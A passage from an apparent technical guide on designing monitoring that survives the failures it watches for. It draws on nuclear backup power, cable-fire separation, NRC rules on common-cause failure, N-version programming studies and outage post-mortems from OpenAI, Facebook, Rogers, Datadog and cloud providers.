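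The regulation has two limits. It names the loss of AC power but does not mention batteries, though a separate part covers explosions and fires that destroy large areas of a plant. It also requires reasonable protection of the backup equipment only against natural events no larger than those in the plant's design basis. The tsunami at Fukushima was larger than the plant's designers had assumed. Equipment from elsewhere reduces this weakness, but instruments need power before it can arrive.

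Both regulations were in force in July 2026, when the NRC proposed its overhaul of reactor licensing. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the changes would apply to existing plants as well as new ones. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes one change that would let owners use risk estimates to decide which plant modifications need advance approval. Owners who rely on such estimates when changing a display's power supply should check whether the estimates include the mistakes people make when the display is dark, which Oak Ridge's estimates left out.

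### Sizing a battery

Suppose a set of monitoring equipment draws 2 kilowatts at 125 volts and must run for eight hours on a lead-acid battery. The basic calculation is:

2,000 W / 125 V = 16 A

16 A × 8 hours = 128 ampere-hours (Ah)

A battery rated at 128 Ah would be too small, because it loses capacity with age and in the cold. The designer multiplies by three factors:

128 × 1.25 × 1.11 × 1.10 ≈ 195 Ah

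These factors agree with IEEE 485, the IEEE's recommended practice for sizing lead-acid batteries. The 1.25 allows for ageing, since owners normally replace a lead-acid battery when its capacity has fallen to 80% of its rating, and 1/0.8 is 1.25. The 1.11 corrects for a battery at 60°F (about 16°C) when its rating assumes 77°F (25°C). The 1.10 is a design margin for load growth and imperfect maintenance, for which the standard suggests 10 to 15%.

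A new 195 Ah battery in a warm room would run the equipment for about 12 hours. Connecting more equipment would reduce the four-hour margin, which is needed when the battery is old and the room is cold.

The calculation still slightly underestimates the battery size needed. Equipment that needs constant power draws more current as the battery's voltage falls. If the battery may drop to 105 volts before the equipment stops, the final current is 19 A instead of 16 A. Using 19 A for the whole eight hours gives about 233 Ah, so the right size is between that and the earlier figure. The 2 kilowatts should also include the inverter's own losses. The ampere-hours a battery can deliver also depend on how fast it discharges. The method works here because manufacturers commonly rate these batteries over eight hours, but a battery that must deliver its energy in one hour may provide only half to two-thirds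 of its rated ampere-hours. IEEE 485 accounts for this by using discharge data for the particular cell and calculating each period of the load separately.

Shedding load often helps more than buying a bigger battery. Suppose the crew can cut the load to 0.5 kilowatts, or 4 A, by switching off everything except the most important displays. If they do so after *t* hours, the 128 Ah available from an old, cold battery will last for:

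*t* + (128 − 16*t*)/4 = 32 − 3*t* hours

| When the crew sheds the load | How long the battery lasts |
|---|---|
| Never | 8 hours |
| After 4 hours | 20 hours |
| After 1 hour | 29 hours |
| Immediately | 32 hours |

Each hour of delay in opening breakers shortens monitoring by three hours, so before an incident begins, the crew needs a list of which breakers to open. To identify the displays that must stay on, designers can use their earlier list of the decisions people must make during an incident.

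Buying the 195 Ah battery is safer than buying a smaller one that depends on load shedding. With load shedding, one hour at 16 A and seven at 4 A add up to 44 Ah, or about 67 Ah with the three factors. But if nobody sheds the load, an old battery of that size lasts only 2 hours 45 minutes in the cold. With the 195 Ah battery, the owner can still shed load to get extra time.

A second power cut may follow the first, so the charger should be able to restore 128 Ah within a day while also running the equipment. This requires about 22 A, allowing 10% for charging losses.

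### Choosing a supply and testing it

| Choice | Why use it | How it tends to fail | A useful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | It takes over with no gap | It loses capacity without anyone noticing | Discharge it at the real load and time it |
| Generator | It runs as long as it has fuel and cooling | It does not start, connect or keep running | Start it from cold and run the real load for hours |
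| Shared supply | The owner has less equipment to maintain | One fault disables several channels | Switch it off in a planned test and list what goes dark |
| Dedicated supply | A fault affects one channel | Someone forgets one of many small batteries | Check every unit against a full inventory |
| Automatic transfer | It can act within milliseconds | Its control circuit fails, or it connects to an unusable source | Apply low and high voltage as well as none |
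| Manual transfer | It needs little equipment | Nobody is free, or nobody knows how | Have the night shift do it against the clock |

Anything that must run for more than a few hours usually needs both a battery and a generator, and the designer should check that each can work after the other has failed. The generator should be able to start without the UPS it is meant to take over from. If it needs the UPS to start, as at Forsmark, the starting circuit needs its own battery.

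A dedicated battery is probably worth the extra maintenance for the few displays that people need most. It can be small, since a few gauges draw far less power than the lights and computers that often share their UPS. The recorders in aircraft and ships, covered in a later section, use small batteries for a similar reason. A dedicated supply is less attractive for an organisation that already struggles to maintain its batteries. At Nine Mile Point, each UPS had its own control batteries, and they were dead in all five units that failed.

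Computers need automatic transfer to backup power because nobody can throw a switch within milliseconds. The bypass should also work by hand, with the steps posted beside it, since manual action restored power at both Nine Mile Point and Forsmark. But a person should check what caused the loss before connecting a second supply, because a short circuit in the equipment can bring down the healthy supply and every other channel on it.

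The usual test of a UPS is to switch off its input and see whether the equipment stays on. Both plants' units might well have passed it, because one incident began with half the normal voltage and the other with about 120% of it, rather than a complete loss of power. A better test raises and lowers the input voltage, both gradually and suddenly, and repeats the dip with the control batteries disconnected. The owner should test one unit at a time, with temporary power for the instruments, and recharge any battery the test drained before moving to the next unit.

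## Separating redundant channels and making them different

The five UPS units that failed at Nine Mile Point shared a wiring design, so one dip in voltage shut them all down. A designer can protect redundant channels by keeping them apart, so that one fire or short circuit can't reach both, or by building them differently, so that one defect doesn't disable both. Each method protects against causes of failure that the other doesn't. If two identical recorders are at opposite ends of a site, a fire in one room won't destroy both, but the same bug may still crash them both.

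### The fire at Browns Ferry

On March 22, 1975, two reactors were running at Browns Ferry, in Alabama, while workers built a third. One of the workers used a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall, and set fire to the foam that sealed the gap. The wall enclosed the cable spreading room, directly below the control room that both running reactors shared. Cables from the control room's switches, gauges and alarms ran through the floor into this room and from there to the rest of the plant (Lochbaum, 2015, *Fire at the Nuclear Plant*).

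The Browns Ferry fire started at about 12:20 p.m. NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry* reports that about 20 minutes later operators noticed controls and instruments behaving oddly, especially those for emergency core cooling. Emergency pumps started although the reactor had plenty of water. An operator shut down Unit 1 at 12:51. Three minutes later the plant lost electrical boards that supplied cooling equipment, and at 1:00 the valves in the main steam pipes closed, which cut off the steam that drove the feedwater pumps.

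Nuclear Engineering International reports that during the 1975 cable fire at Browns Ferry, lights on the control panels gave incorrect indications and circuits in both redundant safety divisions were failing. A division is one complete set of redundant equipment, with its own power and cables. The fire burned for more than six hours and disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems and most of Unit 2's because, as Lochbaum notes in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (2016), it damaged the cables of the safety systems and of their backups. The plant also lost the systems it normally used to remove heat after shutdown, according to *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Power Station* (1975), a bulletin the NRC issued two days after the fire. The water in Unit 1 fell from about 16 feet above the fuel to about 4 feet. The crew then lowered the pressure and added water with a condensate booster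 pump, which was not part of the emergency equipment.

The wiring to the indicator lights, which only showed the crew the equipment's status, seems to have helped disable that equipment. The designers had not classed these wires as safety equipment, so they let them run alongside cables from the other division and relied on resistors to keep faults out of the safety circuits. When the fire damaged the wires, faults apparently spread through them to the power supplies of both divisions.

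### Distance, barriers and isolation

IEEE standard 384, which the NRC endorses in Regulatory Guide 1.75, covers the separation of safety-grade circuits. Both documents first appeared in 1974, too late to affect the layout of Browns Ferry. The standard's basic distances between open trays of redundant cables are 1 foot horizontally and 3 feet vertically in a cable spreading room, and 3 feet and 5 feet in general plant areas. Those distances are meant to stop an electrical fault in one tray from igniting the next, and would do little against a fire that spread along the cables for hours.

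The NRC dealt with larger fires in Appendix R to 10 CFR Part 50, which it adopted in 1980 for plants that had been operating before 1979. If one fire area contains both sets of the equipment needed for shutdown, the owner must keep one set free of fire damage in one of these ways:

- a barrier between them that can withstand fire for three hours
- more than 20 feet of horizontal distance with nothing combustible in between, plus fire detectors and automatic extinguishers
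- a one-hour enclosure around one set, again with detectors and automatic extinguishers

(Inside the containment building the options are somewhat different, and since 2004 owners have been able to adopt a risk-based fire standard instead.)

Redundant cables are hardest to keep apart near the people who read the instruments. The cables from two gauges can run through separate corridors for most of their length, but they have to end in the same room if one operator needs to see both gauges. Appendix R therefore requires another way to shut down the plant if an owner can't protect either set of cables in a particular area. That alternative must be independent of the area and include direct readings of the variables the crew needs. A second control panel elsewhere meets this requirement only if its signals don't pass through the first control room.

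Electrical isolation stops a fault from travelling along a wire that has to connect two systems. A common method is to convert the signal to light and back, since an optical fibre can't carry a high voltage or a short circuit. To test an isolator, an engineer applies the worst credible voltage to the unprotected side and checks that the reading on the protected side doesn't change. IEEE 384 also covers ordinary circuits that share a tray or a supply with safety circuits. The owner has to isolate them or treat them as part of the safety circuits' division from then on. This rule would have applied to the indicator lights at Browns Ferry.

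### When channels exchange data

Two channels in separate buildings, connected by fibre, can still fail together because of the messages they exchange. Suppose recorder A requests recorder B's latest reading so that it can raise an alarm if the two readings disagree. If B stops responding and A's program keeps waiting for a reply, A stops too. If B sends a badly formed message that A's program doesn't handle, A may crash. And if A replaces its own reading with B's, both recorders can show the same wrong number.

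In August 2006, operators at Browns Ferry shut down Unit 3 by hand after both of its recirculation pumps stopped. The pumps had no physical fault, but their controllers had stopped responding because of excessive traffic on a network they shared with other plant equipment.

General Design Criterion 24 already limits connections between the systems that protect a reactor and those that control it. NRC's *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (draft DG-1251 Revision 1, 2025) treats independence of data communication as a separate requirement alongside physical, functional and electrical independence. NRC staff want each channel to process its signals, from the sensor to the device that acts, without relying on redundant channels or outside systems. In the example, A should do its own work on a fixed schedule and read B's latest message only if one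 has arrived. If the message is old or out of range, A should reject it and show B as missing.

A one-way hardware link, or data diode, can enforce part of this separation. It might have a light source at the sending end and a light detector at the receiving end, with no equipment for sending data back, so a software setting can't reverse it. NRC staff would accept such a device as one way to keep outsiders from reaching a safety system electronically. If a protected channel sends its readings through a diode to an office network, malware, junk traffic or a crash on that network can't spread back to the channel.

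A one-way link protects only the sender. Wrong readings can still pass through it, and the receiver still needs protection from bad messages. The sender also gets no acknowledgement, so it can't tell when data has gone missing. Numbering the messages and sending one every second, even when nothing has changed, lets the receiver detect a gap. If redundant channels compare readings in both directions, a pair of one-way links between them provides no barrier, because a fault can cross in either direction.

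The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in June 1996 because of a defect shared by its two identical units for measuring motion and a misleading message from one of them. In each unit, a number grew too large for the space the software allotted to it. The backup unit shut down first, and the main unit followed about a twentieth of a second later. The main unit then sent diagnostic data to the flight computer, which treated part of it as real flight data and swung the engines as far as they would go. Separating the units wouldn't have helped, because both ran the same program on nearly the same input.

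### NRC policy on shared digital defects

Digital equipment is more exposed to shared defects than the analog equipment it replaces, because testing can't cover everything a program might do. NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), known as Branch Technical Position 7-19, covers how NRC staff should review systems for design defects that stay hidden until an event or plant condition triggers them in several divisions at once. The staff consider redundant divisions potentially vulnerable if they have identical requirements or designs, identical copies of software, or unidentified dependencies. A shared defect may also start equipment when it isn't needed, so reviewers have to consider false actions as well as failures to act.

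The Commission, which heads the NRC, revised the underlying policy in May 2023 in decision SRM-SECY-22-0076. Its text is in Veil (2023), *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*. An applicant must look for vulnerabilities to digital common-cause failure throughout the plant, analyse each one, and show that the plant can prevent it, cope with it, or tolerate it because the risk is small. A diverse backup is one way to cope. It may perform a different function from the main system and need not be safety-grade if its quality is good enough. An operator pressing a button can also count if there is enough time.

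The policy separately requires main control room displays and controls that the same defect is unlikely to disable. Operators must be able to use them to monitor the plant and start critical safety functions, although an applicant may propose an equally safe alternative. The displays may themselves be digital. This requirement is probably the most valuable part of the policy for monitoring, because it covers the case where the whole digital system has failed or is showing false values.

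The NRC currently applies the 1991 edition of IEEE 603 to new designs, and that edition has no clause on common-cause failure. The 2018 edition has one, clause 5.16. On December 19, 2025, NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposed adding the 2018 edition to the agency's regulations. The clause's first sentence, which requires designers to address common-cause failures that could degrade or defeat a safety function, would be binding. The NRC would treat the rest of the clause as advice on how to meet that requirement.

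That rule does not appear to be final as of early December 2026. Comments closed on February 17, and in September the Nuclear Innovation Alliance listed October 30 as the planned publication date for the final rule. DG-1251 describes the regulation as already changed because it was drafted to accompany the finished rule, so readers could wrongly conclude that the change has taken effect. The guide is also still a draft, but the 2023 policy applies with or without it.

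### When a risk argument can replace diversity

Under the 2023 policy, an applicant can leave out a diverse backup by showing either that the common-cause failure would not be significant to risk or that other measures deal with it adequately. The evidence that those measures are adequate must be stronger for more serious failures. Otherwise, the plant must have a diverse backup. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022) had asked the Commission for this flexibility, including the option of having no diverse automatic system.

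Risk depends on how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. In the proposed rule, NRC staff accept that either a very low likelihood or minor consequences can help to justify a design, case by case. An argument about consequences is much easier to check. An engineer assumes that every copy of the program stops or gives the same wrong output, and calculates what happens to the plant. Nobody has a good way to estimate how likely these failures are, and NRC staff write that traditional design analysis can't predict it. A claim that two copies of a program are very unlikely to share a harmful bug should therefore carry little weight without other support, such as a program simple enough to test completely.

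Some owners may be able to make this judgement without asking the NRC first. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) describes a November draft revision of the guidance on 10 CFR 50.59, the rule on which plant changes need no prior approval. The draft would remove wording that seemed to bar owners from using that rule for digital changes to the systems that shut down a reactor or start its emergency equipment. It would also clarify that the guidance on qualitative assessments is meant to cover software common-cause failure. Owners would still have to meet the tests in 50.59. An owner can easily write a qualitative assessment to favour a design it has already chosen, so someone outside the project should review it.

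### Kinds of diversity

NUREG/CR-6303, a 1994 guide to analysing reactor protection systems, lists six kinds of diversity. NUREG/CR-7007, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory prepared for the NRC in 2010, splits equipment diversity into two kinds and renames some of the others. The table applies these kinds of diversity to the chemical tank.

| Kind in NUREG/CR-6303 | Kind in NUREG/CR-7007 | What might differ between two level channels |
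|---|---|---|
| Design | Design | One is analog and the other digital |
| Equipment | Equipment manufacturer; logic processing equipment | Different companies make them, or they use different processors |
| Functional | Function | One stops the pump and the other opens a drain |
| Human | Life-cycle | Separate teams design, test and maintain them |
| Signal | Signal | One measures level and the other the tank's weight |
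| Software | Logic | They use different algorithms and programs |

Some of these kinds of diversity protect better than others. Two brands of gauge may contain the same chip, and two programming teams may have worked from the same faulty specification. Measuring weight as well as level protects better because the channels then respond differently to the liquid itself. The Oak Ridge report groups the kinds into strategies, based on practice in nuclear power and other industries, but it does not address whether a system needs diversity. It also includes a method for scoring how diverse a system is. NRC staff warn that nobody has benchmarked this method and that a score should not be the only justification for a design.

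A cheaper option is data diversity, which *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* lists as a way to tolerate design faults. Both channels run the same program but get their input in slightly different forms, perhaps sampled a few milliseconds apart. If only one exact value triggers a bug, one channel may avoid it. Data diversity would not have helped on Ariane 5, because any reading near the true speed was too large.

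### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software diversity is appealing because two programs that failed independently would very rarely fail together. Researchers had proposed N-version programming, which runs several different versions of a program and takes a majority vote. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

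Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random test cases and compared the answers with those of a separate reference program.

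Individually the programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct answers more than 99.9% of the time. The worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together:

| Programs that failed on the same test | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, more than one would have failed on about 126 tests. The actual number was ten times as high, far more than chance could explain, and programs from different universities also failed together. In one kind of mistake, programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but can give the wrong answer when the computer rounds.

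The same counts show how much the extra programs were worth:

| System | Failures per million tests, on average | If the programs were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 702 |
| Two programs, failing only if both fail | 13 | 0.4 |
| Three programs, failing if at least two fail | 37 | 1.1 |

So a vote among three programs was about 19 times as reliable as a single program, instead of more than 600 times. When one program failed, a second one chosen at random failed with it about 1.8% of the time, whereas identical copies would have failed together every time. The 1.8% figure is comparable to the beta factors for nuclear hardware, though this may well be a coincidence.

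Supporters of N-version programming, notably Algirdas Avižienis of UCLA, objected that students had written the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment and that it lacked the disciplined process their method required. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only whether separately written programs fail independently, and had never claimed that several versions were no better than one. The criticism of the process does limit how far the numbers apply elsewhere, since professional teams might well make fewer shared mistakes. But in a NASA-sponsored experiment published in 1991, teams at four universities wrote 20 programs under a more formal process, and these also failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Anyone who claims that two new programs fail independently should therefore have to demonstrate it.

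### Why some inputs are hard for everyone

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation shortly before the experiment appeared. Programmers who never speak to each other may still find the same parts of a problem difficult. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. For a random input:

chance that one program fails = average of θ

chance that two both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

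The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise two programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their authors worked in complete isolation.

Suppose 1% of inputs are tricky, and a program has a 10% chance of failing on each of those and never fails on the rest. One program fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of inputs. Two such programs fail together on 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001 of inputs, which is 100 times the 0.000001 expected if their failures were independent. Steam had the same effect in the first section's example of the steam-filled room as tricky inputs have here.

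Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs developed by different methods, A and B, which may find different inputs hard:

chance that both fail = (average of θ<sub>A</sub>) × (average of θ<sub>B</sub>) + covariance of θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub>

The covariance can be negative. If method A has trouble with 1% of inputs and method B with another 1% that doesn't overlap, the two programs never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. If half the inputs that trouble A also trouble B, the programs fail together on 0.00005 of inputs, half as often as two programs developed by the same method.

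The tank's owner can therefore choose a second channel by asking what makes the first one fail and looking for a method that handles those conditions well. Residue can jam a float but may hardly affect a scale under the tank. A change in the liquid's density would cause an error in converting the scale's weight reading to a level, but would barely affect the float. Hiring a second team to write the same float software offers much weaker protection. Nobody knows all the difficult conditions beforehand, so the covariance is usually a guess until somebody tests both channels on the same cases. A later section covers the same question for AI monitors.

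### When redundancy makes things worse

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding backups can reduce safety. He wrote mainly about guards at nuclear sites, but the argument also applies to monitoring.

Added parts bring new ways to fail. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal added late in the design as a safety feature came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Additions can make a monitoring system less reliable in the same way. Suppose two independent gauges, each with its own display, are each dead with probability 0.01, so the chance that both are dead is 0.0001. The owner adds a third gauge and sends all three through a selector that picks a working one. The chance that all three are dead is only 0.000001, but if the selector itself fails with probability 0.0002, the operators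 lose their reading about twice as often as before. Designers can catch this by including every selector, voter and connecting cable in the fault tree and comparing the total failure probability with and without the addition. Giving the third gauge its own display is often better than adding a selector.

People can also introduce new failures. If each guard has a one-in-1,000 chance of being a thief, a force of 100 has about a 10% chance of including at least one. In logging, the similar risk grows with the number of people who can delete records. Administrators of a second log should have no rights over the first, because otherwise adding the second log also adds people who can destroy both.

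Sagan's second point is that people do less when they think somebody else is watching. Two engineers who both receive an alert may each assume that the other is handling it, and a reviewer who knows that a colleague has already approved a change may read it less carefully. An owner can reduce this by making one named person responsible for each alert and passing it to the next person if they don't acknowledge it in time. When two people check the same record, each should write down a conclusion before seeing the other's. Planting a few harmless faults shows whether the second check catches any that the first missed.

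Third, people may use up the added safety by taking more risk. Before the Challenger accident, NASA kept flying shuttles whose booster seals had shown damage, partly because each joint had a second seal behind the first. A plant with two level gauges might fill its tank faster, or leave a broken gauge for months because the other still works. Nuclear plants discourage such delays by limiting how long a safety channel may be out of service before the crew must act, which can include shutting down the reactor. A tank's owner could write a similar limit into the operating procedure and set the filling speed as if there were only one gauge. If managers later want to fill faster because of the second gauge, they should have to recalculate the risk, counting the gauges' common-cause failures as well as their independent ones.

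## Monitoring a software system without depending on it

Monitoring for a large software system usually runs on the same machines as everything else, and engineers reach both through the same network and login page. A plant, by contrast, can run the cables from two gauges through separate corridors. The support-system checklist still applies to software, but the monitoring often depends on the system that has just failed.

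### From the host to the engineer

A measurement or log entry typically takes the route below. The right-hand column lists what each step commonly shares with the monitored system.

```
Host, running an agent     control plane, name lookup
  -> collector             network, name lookup, control plane
  -> queue                 control plane, cloud region
  -> store                 cloud region, login
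  -> alert rule            control plane, cloud region
  -> pager                 network, name lookup
  -> engineer              network, login
```

A small program called an agent runs on each machine, or host, and gathers data. A collector receives data from many agents, and a queue holds it until the store can accept it. Alert rules check the stored data for signs of trouble, and the pager calls the engineer on duty, who then has to log in to see the data or repair anything.

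The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names into network addresses on the internet, and many companies also run their own internal version. If DNS fails, an agent may have a working connection but no address to send its data to. The control plane is the part of a computing platform that people use to manage and repair it, while the data plane does the platform's actual work.

Keeping the logs in a different cloud region (a group of data centres in one area) from the system helps, but the second region can be too close to the first. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026), citing an outage tracker, reports that drone strikes in March 2026 damaged Amazon's cloud facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and that some data held only in those regions could not be recovered. The tracker dates the two outages a day apart. A company with its logs in one region and its backup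 in the other could have lost both.

### OpenAI: locked out by a monitoring tool

On December 11, 2024, new monitoring software caused ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services to fail for more than four hours. OpenAI describes the outage in *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*.

OpenAI ran hundreds of clusters, which are groups of machines managed by a system called Kubernetes. Each machine in a cluster is a node, and management requests go to the cluster's API servers, which are part of its control plane. OpenAI deployed a new telemetry service to collect more detailed measurements of its control planes. The service's configuration made every node send resource-intensive requests to the API servers, and each request used more resources in a larger cluster.

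If every node sends a request, and the work to serve each request is proportional to the number of nodes, the total load grows with the square of the cluster's size. In a hypothetical example, a cluster of 2,000 nodes would get 400 times the load of a test cluster of 100. This kind of growth helps explain why OpenAI saw no problem when it tried the service in a test cluster the day before. Engineers had also checked how much processor time and memory the service would use, but not the load on the API servers.

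Programs in the clusters found each other through DNS, which needed the control plane. Each node kept a cache of recent DNS answers, so for a while everything seemed to work. The cached answers expired over about 20 minutes, while the rollout continued to more clusters. Once the caches were empty, the nodes sent far more lookups to the DNS servers, which put still more load on the control plane.

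| Time (Pacific) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:23 p.m. | OpenAI merged the change, which started the deployment |
| 2:51 | The change began reaching clusters |
| 3:13 | Alerts notified engineers |
| 3:16 | Engineers identified the cause; customers began to notice minor problems |
| 3:20 | The change reached the last clusters |
| 3:27 | Engineers began moving traffic away from affected clusters |
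| 3:40 | The effect on customers peaked |
| 4:36 | The first cluster recovered |
| 7:38 | All clusters had recovered |

Engineers identified the cause three minutes after the first alert, but then needed more than four hours to finish the repair. To remove the telemetry service, they had to send a command through the API servers, which were too overloaded to accept it. So they shrank clusters to reduce the load, blocked network access to the management interface to keep new requests out, and added API server capacity. Eventually they regained enough control to delete the service. Some clusters still required manual work because many programs were starting at once and trying to download what they needed.

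OpenAI promised five changes. It would roll out infrastructure changes in phases and monitor the control plane as well as the services. It would test whether the data plane could survive without the control plane, and deliberately release bad changes to see whether its systems detected them. It would build emergency access to the API servers, which it lacked. It would reduce the data plane's dependence on the control plane for DNS. It would also make clusters start faster and regularly practice replacing a whole cluster.

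Two outside engineers thought simpler measures might have helped, though both were guessing at details that OpenAI had not published. Mauskop (2024), in *Breaking down OpenAI's outage*, argued that a couple of lines of Kubernetes configuration could have made the incident much less severe if OpenAI's setup resembled the one at Mauskop's company, Render. An engineer writing on the blog ahmet.im asked why the DNS servers had not kept giving out old answers. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) describes the outage as another case of a reliable system failing because of a part added to improve its reliability, much like the loose metal at Fermi 1.

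### Facebook and Rogers: tools that went down with the network

On October 4, 2021, a maintenance command meant to assess capacity on Facebook's backbone, the network joining its data centres, disconnected the whole backbone. A bug in a checking tool prevented it from blocking the command. Facebook's DNS servers were designed to withdraw their addresses from the internet if they could not reach the data centres (Facebook, 2021). They all did so, which made them unreachable although they were still running.

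The loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools that engineers would have used to investigate. Facebook had out-of-band access, a way to manage a system without going through that system, but this was down too, and Facebook did not explain why. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, where security measures made it slow to get in and hard to change anything on the routers. Facebook considers these obstacles acceptable in return for better protection on ordinary days. That may justify the security measures, but it does not justify a backup route that fails along with the main one.

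Rogers, a Canadian telecoms company, had no separate route for managing its routers. At 4:43 a.m. on July 8, 2022, its staff deleted a filter from a router's configuration. Routing data flooded the network's core routers, and they stopped handling traffic within 15 minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), written for Canada's telecoms regulator, found that the network for managing the routers ran over the same core. The operations centre had no backup connection from another provider.

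Most of the staff relied on Rogers for their phones and internet too. Nearly five hours into the outage, the company was sending SIM cards from competing networks to its remote sites so that people there could talk to each other. Engineers could not at first read the error logs on the failed routers and took about 14 hours to find the cause, whereas OpenAI's engineers, who had working monitoring, took three minutes to find theirs. The comparison is rough because Rogers had made several changes that night and its engineers had to work out which one to undo, but earlier access to the router logs would probably have shortened the search a great deal.

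### Datadog: a monitoring company without monitoring

Datadog sells monitoring to other companies and monitors itself with its own product. At 06:00 UTC on March 8, 2023, an automatic update began disconnecting the machines running its service, eventually more than half of them. De Vesine (2023) describes the company's response in *2023-03-08 incident*.

Datadog runs a basic set of monitors entirely outside its own infrastructure that use the service as a customer would. During its incident on 8 March 2023, two teams were paged at 06:08. One was alerted by its own product's automation and assumed that the fault was local. The other was alerted by the outside monitors and soon recognised a much wider failure, though it took about 10 minutes to open a high-severity incident because the tool for doing so kept failing. Datadog's *2023-03-08 Incident* (2023) attributes the first alert, at 06:03,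 to "internal monitoring", so the outside monitors may not have been the fastest, but they were more useful for judging the scale of the problem.

The responders then needed tens of minutes to work out whether Datadog was still accepting customers' data. They did not identify the update as the trigger until 11:36. In a conference talk about the outage, de Vesine (2023) recalled that a first quick check had shown Datadog evaluating no alerts for any customer. A customer with no other monitoring would have received no alerts, just as if its systems were working normally.

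When Datadog lost half its machines in an outage, customers could see almost none of their data. De Vesine, Thomas and Kowalewski write in *Failure is inevitable* that the system withheld results until it had processed all the relevant data. This was meant to prevent false alarms. If a customer was counting running machines and half the reports were late, a partial count would make it look as if half the machines had died. But during the outage some data was always missing, so pages loaded with nothing on them.

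The redesigned system shows partial results where they are accurate. It can skip over a backlog to reach live data, and it writes incoming data to disk much earlier. During the outage, Datadog permanently lost some data that existed only on machines that failed, and some more when buffers overflowed on machines that kept running. The company has since had 30% fewer significant incidents affecting customers' monitors, although de Vesine and colleagues caution that such incidents are too rare and varied for totals to be a complete measure. Partial results should also be labeled as such, so a chart drawn from half the hosts should show how many are reporting.

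### When the cloud provider's own pages fail

Customers of a cloud provider often learn about an outage from its status page, but that page can depend on the system it reports on. According to CRN's *Google Cloud, Cloudflare Apologize For Massive Outage*, Google's engineers found the cause of the June 12, 2025 Google Cloud outage within 10 minutes, but Google could not post to its status page for about an hour because the outage had disabled it too. Some customers' monitoring also failed, according to Google's report, which Ventrata, a Google customer, copied to its own status page.

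That October, a fault in DNS records for one of the databases at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, made part of the company's customer support system unreliable. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that the support site moved to another region as planned. The site was also designed to bypass a service holding account details if requests to that service failed. But the service returned invalid answers, which the site accepted, and legitimate customers could not open a support case for almost three hours.

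Monitoring can also fail after the main system comes back. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft 365 Down Again?* reported that after Microsoft 365's long outage on November 12 and 13, 2026, a spike in requests overloaded a service that monitors meeting-room equipment, and administrators saw devices listed as "unmonitored". Showing that label was at least better than continuing to show an outdated "healthy" status.

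A provider can avoid some of this by separating the status page from the service. Cloudflare (2026), a company that carries traffic for many websites, rebuilt its status page in August with notifications that do not pass through its own infrastructure. Customers should still have a way to detect an outage without relying on the provider's announcement.

### Out-of-band access and an outside probe

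After its outage, Rogers built a management network with its own routers, and bought connections from other providers to reach equipment at critical sites. Xona Partners consider such separation mandatory and suggest adding satellite links for the most important locations.

The operator has to pay for the extra equipment, keep it updated and secure it, because it gives attackers another way in. The backup route is also prone to faults that go unnoticed, because nobody uses it on an ordinary day. Buying it from a different provider may not make it independent. Some smaller Canadian internet providers ran on Rogers' network, so a backup line from one of them would have failed when that network did.

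Out-of-band access would not have solved OpenAI's problem, because engineers could reach the API servers, but the servers were too busy to respond. The remedy is to reserve capacity for administrators. Kubernetes has a feature that can rank their requests above those from automatic agents, and ahmet.im describes using it this way.

An outside probe is a small program that runs on another provider's machines and regularly does what a user would do, such as logging in and loading a page. It is cheap to run, and Datadog's experience suggests that it is good at showing whether a failure is widespread. But it can detect only what is visible from outside the system. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* could describe how Facebook's routes and DNS had vanished during the outage, but the cause lay in Facebook's backbone, which outsiders could not observe.

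The probe's own connection can also fail and cause a false alarm. Running the probe from three places and paging only when at least two detect an outage prevents most false alarms, provided that the three don't share a provider. The probe also needs a path to the pager that doesn't go through the monitored system, because an outage would otherwise block its alerts.

### Alerting on silence

An alarm that is normally silent is also silent when it has failed. A heartbeat alert deals with this problem by having the monitored system send a signal at regular intervals to a receiver elsewhere, which pages an engineer when the signals stop.

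The best place to generate the heartbeat is at the end of the path farthest from the receiver. An alert rule that is always true can send a test alert every minute through the real queue, store and pager software to an outside receiver. If any step fails, the receiver stops getting the test alerts. A heartbeat from a separate program on the host is much weaker evidence that the path works, because that program may keep running after the logging agent has frozen.

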